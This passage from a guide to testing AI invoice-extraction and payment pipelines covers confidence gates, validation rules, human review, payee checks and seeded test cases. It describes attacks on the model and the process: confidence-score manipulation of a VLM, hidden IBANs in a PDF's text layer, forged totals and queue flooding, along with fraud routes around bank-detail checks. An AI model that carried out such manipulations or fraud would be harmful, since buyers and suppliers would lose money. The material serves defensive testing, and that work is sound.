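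Before the test, the tester should freeze the models, the threshold and the index of past layouts, since an index that grows during the test can change the scores. The tester can then keep each document edit that raises the score of a wrong value and discard those that lower it. A real attacker probably can't see the score, but might learn almost as much by noticing which invoices the buyer pays quickly. The tester should also record the features used to compute each score, so that engineers can find out why an error got through.

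Suppose 200 altered invoices produce 40 wrong amounts, and the gate accepts six of them. The model's error rate is 20%, but the attack success rate is 3%, because the gate stopped the other 34 errors. The tester also has to count how many correct values the gate accepts on the unaltered controls, because a gate that declines everything would stop all 40 errors but be useless.

Some attacks change the confidence score but not the extracted value. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, showed that an attacker can keep a VLM's answers unchanged while making a gate reject correct ones and accept incorrect ones. Comparing only the extracted values before and after such an attack would show no difference, so testers also have to compare the scores and the gate's decisions. If the attack sends many correct values to review,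 an attacker could use it to flood the review queue.

The tester should also check what happens to fields that have no score. The models in Jin and colleagues' system omit absent fields, and the system scores only the values they return. If both models miss a line that deducts a 500.00 deposit, there is no value for the system to score or the gate to decline. A pipeline can score omissions separately, or send the invoice to a person whenever a field that the supplier normally fills is missing.

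## Validation rules, human review and payment controls

When the acceptance gate declines a value, the payment process still has to stop the payment. The process *fails safely* if any doubt, error or timeout leaves the payment on hold, with the reason and evidence recorded. If the money goes out because a check never finished, the process has failed unsafely.

Lonkar lists events that should send a document to review or quarantine, including an invalid record, a critical field with no visible evidence, a failed rule and a timeout. If the software books the example invoice, loses the confirmation and tries again, the second attempt must not create a second payment. After a fixed number of attempts, the file should go to a separate queue with an incident number. For each held payment, the record should include an image of the disputed value, the characters as printed, the converted value and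 the rule that failed.

The process can respond to a doubtful invoice in four ways:

| Response | Suitable case | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the file | A password-protected PDF | The supplier has to send it again | The supplier never learns of the rejection |
| Return a partial record | A stain over the invoice number only | A clerk fills in one field | Later software treats the record as complete |
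| Ask for a new copy | A cropped page | Days of waiting | The request goes to the criminal who sent the file |
| Send it to a person | Two models disagree about the total | A minute or so of a clerk's time | The clerk approves the wrong value |

Human review of invoices may take less time than expected. *MADP* (2026), which describes a working invoice pipeline, reports about 45 seconds of review per flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds for fully manual processing. At that rate, even a pipeline that flagged every invoice would save more than half of the clerks' time. However, 45 seconds may not be enough to check an invoice properly.

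### What the rules catch on the example invoice

| Record | Net + tax = gross | IBAN checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Gross misread as 1,140.00 | Fails | Passes |
| One wrong digit in the IBAN | Passes | Fails |
| Forged amounts of 1,500.00, 300.00 and 1,800.00 | Passes | Passes |
| A criminal's own valid IBAN | Passes | Passes |

Jin and colleagues include the IBAN checksum among their rules. To check an IBAN, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1.

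Misreading one digit changes the long number by *d* × 10^k, where *d* is between 1 and 9. The remainder always changes, because 97 is prime and divides neither *d* nor any power of 10. For example, reading a 5 as an 8 in the thousands place adds 3,000, and the remainder becomes 91. Swapping two neighbouring digits that differ also always changes the remainder.

An IBAN with several wrong digits passes the checksum about one time in 97. The risk is small for a single reading, but some pipelines rerun the model until the checksum passes. If a bad scan makes the model return a different wrong IBAN each time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will pass. The tester should check how many attempts the pipeline allows.

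Arithmetic checks are weaker evidence. Lonkar points out that a failed sum may be the supplier's own mistake, and it is easy to trust a correct sum too much. The MADP pipeline raises its confidence in fields that pass such checks to near certainty, even if the model was only moderately confident. The forged invoice for 1,800.00 would get the same increase as an honest one.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) adds a search for each value in the source document, preferably beside a label such as "Total:". This is a good test for an invented tax number, but the forged total would pass because it is on the page beside its label. If the software searches the PDF's stored text instead of the visible page, it will also find a hidden IBAN.

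### Evidence from outside the document

The forged 1,800.00 no longer looks consistent once someone compares it with a purchase order for 1,200.00 net. Three-way matching makes this comparison and also checks that the goods arrived. Other checks use the company's payment history, its supplier file or its card statements. Each catches different problems:

| Check | Changed IBAN | Inflated total | Second copy | Goods never delivered |
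|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and goods received | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the order is already fully billed | Catches it if the goods record is honest |
| Duplicate search | Misses it | Misses it | Usually catches it | Misses it |
| Stored bank details | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Matching software has settings that a dishonest supplier can exploit. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a matching agent that uses tolerances, limits, earlier invoices and customer-specific rules. If a buyer accepts invoices up to 2% above the order, a supplier can add 24.00 to every net amount of 1,200.00. Another agent in the system handles invoices that have no goods receipt, and it can prompt someone to create one. A supplier could then be paid for goods it never delivered, so the tester should send an invoice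 for undelivered goods and check whether anyone creates a receipt to clear the exception.

Validation rules can be out of date. *TRACE* (2026) describes an AI agent handling a $45,000 invoice. The order shows the same amount and an "approved" status, so the agent treats the match as complete. But the order also shows that procurement approval is pending. Current policy requires that approval above $25,000, while the agent's written instructions have an older threshold. A test that took its correct answers from those instructions would mark the agent's decision as correct.

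Systems that compare documents also leave some checking to people. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of its system's field checks needed no manual validation. That figure includes checks with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, which a person still has to notice.

A duplicate search compares an invoice's supplier, number, date and amount with those of earlier invoices. It should ignore spaces and punctuation in the number and allow for misreadings, because a second copy looks new if a zero is read as the letter O. Employees' receipts should also be checked against company card records. An employee who changes a taxi receipt from 24.00 to 84.00 can't change the card statement. This check doesn't work for cash payments, which leave no card record.

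Checking an invoice against the supplier's stored bank details is the most direct defence against a changed IBAN. A criminal may therefore try to change the stored details first, by writing to the accounts department as the supplier and announcing a new bank account. The clerk should confirm the change through a contact already on file, since a telephone number in the letter or on the invoice may be the criminal's. A tester can send such a letter and record which number the clerk calls.

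### The payee-name check

Since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer payers a further check, which compares the payee name entered for a payment with the name on the recipient's account, as Ibec's *Instant Payments and Verification of Payee* (2025) explains. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation introduced the duty, but it applies to all credit transfers, according to Meußer, Huertas and Siebrecht of PwC's German legal practice. The legal text, in Better Regulation's *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers* (2024), requires banks to run the check before the payer can authorise the transfer. Mondaq's *Amendments to the Instant Payments Regulation regarding VoPs* lists the possible results as a match, no match, a close match or "other".

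If the record for the example invoice contains a criminal's IBAN, the account is probably in a name other than the supplier's, and the bank should report no match if the payment software sends the supplier's name. The software should take that name from the supplier file. If it copies both the name and the IBAN from the invoice, the criminal can print his own company's name as the payee and the two will match.

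The check was designed mainly for consumers, and companies can easily lose its benefit. Many send their banks files of payments that they have already authorised, from software that can't handle a reply. Euro Banking Association's *Implementing VOP for bulks*, written shortly before the deadline, explains that they may opt out for files with several payments but, under the EU rules, not for a file with only one. Such files are common. At half of the 18 payment providers surveyed, they made up more than 40% of bulk files. (The German regulator decided to tolerate opt-outs for these too.)

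A company that stays in the scheme can still defeat the check by telling its bank to pay regardless of the result. If the bank asks for confirmation instead, the request may go to a treasurer who doesn't know the supplier and approves the payment anyway. The association suggests checking the name when a company adds a supplier to its records, which leaves time to investigate. But at the time of writing, companies could not link that earlier check to a later payment, and no rule set how long its result stayed valid.

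A company can test the arrangement harmlessly by sending one cent to its own account with a deliberately wrong payee name. It should repeat the test through every route its real payments take, as both single and bulk payments.

### What electronic invoices change

A structured electronic invoice stores the gross total in its own data field. Software can copy the total without OCR or a VLM, so a smudge, an odd layout or altered pixels can't change it. The format also fixes the meaning of the point in "1.234", which could otherwise mark decimals or thousands.

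An invoice's claims can still be false. A criminal can enter an amount of 1,800.00 and his own IBAN in the right fields, and a supplier can bill for goods it never sent. The supplier's software may also fill in the fields wrongly, for example by putting the net amount where the gross belongs. The buyer still needs to check the invoice against the order, the goods record and the stored bank details.

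Some formats, such as Factur-X, attach the structured data to a PDF that people can read. The two parts may differ, which creates the same problem as split-view files. A tester can put the supplier's IBAN on the page and a different one in the structured data, then check whether the process catches the mismatch before payment.

### How reviewers make mistakes

Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they review. Experiments suggest that this rate depends a lot on the kind of error.

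Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that the researchers had chosen but presented as "according to the AI".

| Error in the suggested value | Share corrected | Similar error on an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 1,140.00 for 1,440.00 |
| A real number from the wrong cell | About 77% | The net amount as the gross total |
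| A number that breaks the written definitions | 31% | A credit note booked as an invoice |

All participants saw the same ten tables, so each rate depends on very few examples. More than half of the scored values were wrong, far more than a clerk would see in practice, and people may be less alert when errors are rare. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions misled people.

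It did show that people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one took more effort. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they let more wrong values through. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy (68%) was about the same as the other group's (66%). In a payments department those two mistakes aren't equally serious, since a needless rejection takes a minute to deal with and a wrong IBAN can lose the whole payment. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, but people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong values.

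*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Clerks may be less prone to it than paid volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks like their own work, and the studies that found the bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. Still, experience doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors, as the loan reviewers missed most of the forged statements.

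AI recommendations that link to their source pages can help human reviewers work faster and more accurately. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt cases averaging about 55 pages. Students who saw AI recommendations with quotations linked to the original page were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without help. On the requirement to find evidence for the debt's balance, accuracy rose from 86% to 95%. Students with AI help caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The AI was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so the result may not hold for a weaker system.

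For an invoice, the equivalent is to show the clerk the IBAN as it appears on the page beside the extracted characters. The clerk also needs the supplier's IBAN on file, because the IBAN extracted from a forged invoice can match the page and still belong to the fraudster. Highlighting low-confidence fields, as the MADP interface does, saves time but may draw attention away from a wrong value with a high confidence score.

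A safer method for the IBAN and the total is to hide the extracted value, have the clerk type what is on the page, and have software compare the two. Clinical researchers use a similar method called double data entry, in which two people each enter the same form or one person enters it twice. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* calls it far superior to visual checking or reading aloud. People also make typing errors, and *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports initial error rates of 0.02% to 2.12% per value at its four sites. But a typing error will seldom match the model's error, so the comparison will usually expose it. Restricting this method to two fields keeps the extra work small.

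Hiding only the values that the model is unsure about may reduce some review errors but increase others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found less harm from automation bias but more false negatives when the AI withheld some predictions. Testers should therefore measure missed errors separately for blank and prefilled fields.

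### Tired clerks and flooded queues

Time pressure may explain some of the failures in real courts. Worledge and colleagues estimate that research attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each default judgment, checking more than a dozen requirements. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the team audited.

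After ten minutes, the students' website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. That was a reasonable way to finish an experiment, but in a payment system the same default would release payment for invoices that clerks had no time to check.

An attacker can put reviewers under time pressure by flooding the queue. A clerk who spends 45 seconds on each invoice can review 560 in seven hours. Suppose the queue normally receives 400 a day and an attacker emails 1,000 blurred scans. To clear all 1,400 that day, the clerk would have 18 seconds for each. A forged invoice sent that morning would have a better chance of approval, even if none of the blurred scans were approved.

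Reviewing the riskiest items first helps only partly. In the SNAP simulation, reviewers start with the type of error that has cost the most in the past and move on to the next type if they have time. An attacker who knew the order would choose a type near the bottom. Limiting the number of files per sender and putting unknown senders in a separate queue would keep a flood of files from delaying regular suppliers' invoices. Anything unchecked should stay on hold. Lonkar includes review capacity among the conditions for choosing an acceptance threshold. If no threshold meets both the error limits and the review capacity, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing, and nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

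None of these experiments tested clerks at the end of a shift or during a surge in documents. A company can test both conditions by adding known errors to its own queue and comparing how many the clerks catch at different hours and queue lengths.

### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is an invoice with a known fault that the tester puts among ordinary ones. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task with seeded cases, where AI agents check 60 supplier invoices against the agreed terms. Half of the score depends on whether the agent flags the right invoices and names the right fault. Another 30% measures the share of faulty invoices that the agent flags, because missing a fault is the expensive mistake. The last 20% measures whether the stated reason is specific enough for a reviewer to act on.

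Seeds for the example invoice could enter the process at different points:

| Seeded case | Where it enters | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross changed to 1140.00 | In the record, after extraction | The arithmetic rule |
| Forged total of 1,800.00 | In the inbox | The match with the order |
| A different valid IBAN | In the inbox | The stored bank details |
| A new scan of a paid invoice | In the inbox | The duplicate search |
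| An order database that doesn't reply | During matching | The timeout rule |
| The unaltered invoice | In the inbox | Nothing, the company should pay it |

When one control stops a test case, the later controls are not tested on it. If the arithmetic rule catches every wrong total, the test doesn't show whether the clerks would have caught the errors. The tester should therefore repeat some cases in a test copy of the system with that rule switched off. Any false IBAN should be for an account the company owns, and the tester should also block the final payment step. Clerks may know that tests take place, but they should not know which invoices are part of a test.

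Lonkar separates four results of a review: the clerk corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct value, or passes the case on. If clerks receive 50 wrong totals, correct 40, accept eight and pass two on, their false acceptance rate is 16%. The queue should also contain correct totals, so that the tester can count how often clerks change them.

### Audits of accepted invoices

Seeds measure only how the process handles faults that the tester thought of. To find others, an auditor has to check a sample of the invoices that the system accepted without review. The auditor should compare each one with the order, the goods record and the stored bank details, as well as with the page.

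Checking a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate but finds few errors. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compared random checks of questionnaires with checks of entries that software had flagged. Random checks found one wrong age in 800 entries, while checks of flagged entries found 11 in 416. For the number of children, random checks found nine errors in 800 entries, and checks of flagged entries found 12 in 223. Most flags were false alarms, and flags for age at marriage were not significantly better than random selection at finding errors. A company can use both methods, as long as it calculates its error rate from the random sample only.

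### Retesting after a change

Lonkar treats a change to the model, OCR engine, prompt, preprocessing, schema, rules or threshold as a new version of the system that must qualify again. A new PDF parser or hosting route should also count, since either can change the text an unchanged model receives. The new version should first run alongside the old one without affecting payments, then handle a small share of invoices, with a quick way to switch back.

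Errors that reviewers have already found make useful tests. Megahed and colleagues turned reviewers' corrections of data extracted from research papers into 17 automated checks, which every new configuration had to pass before release. Their final combination of models passed all 17, while each language model used alone failed one. Passing shows that the known faults are gone, but not that overall quality improved, because the team did not ask the reviewers to rate the new output.

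They also gave two models identical instructions, and the models chose the same main label for 74% to 98% of 125 papers, depending on the field. They advise rerunning a sample of old documents after a model change and recording which model produced each record. For invoices, the sample should include some that the old system sent to review. If the new system accepts them, a person should check whether it reads them more accurately or only reports higher confidence.
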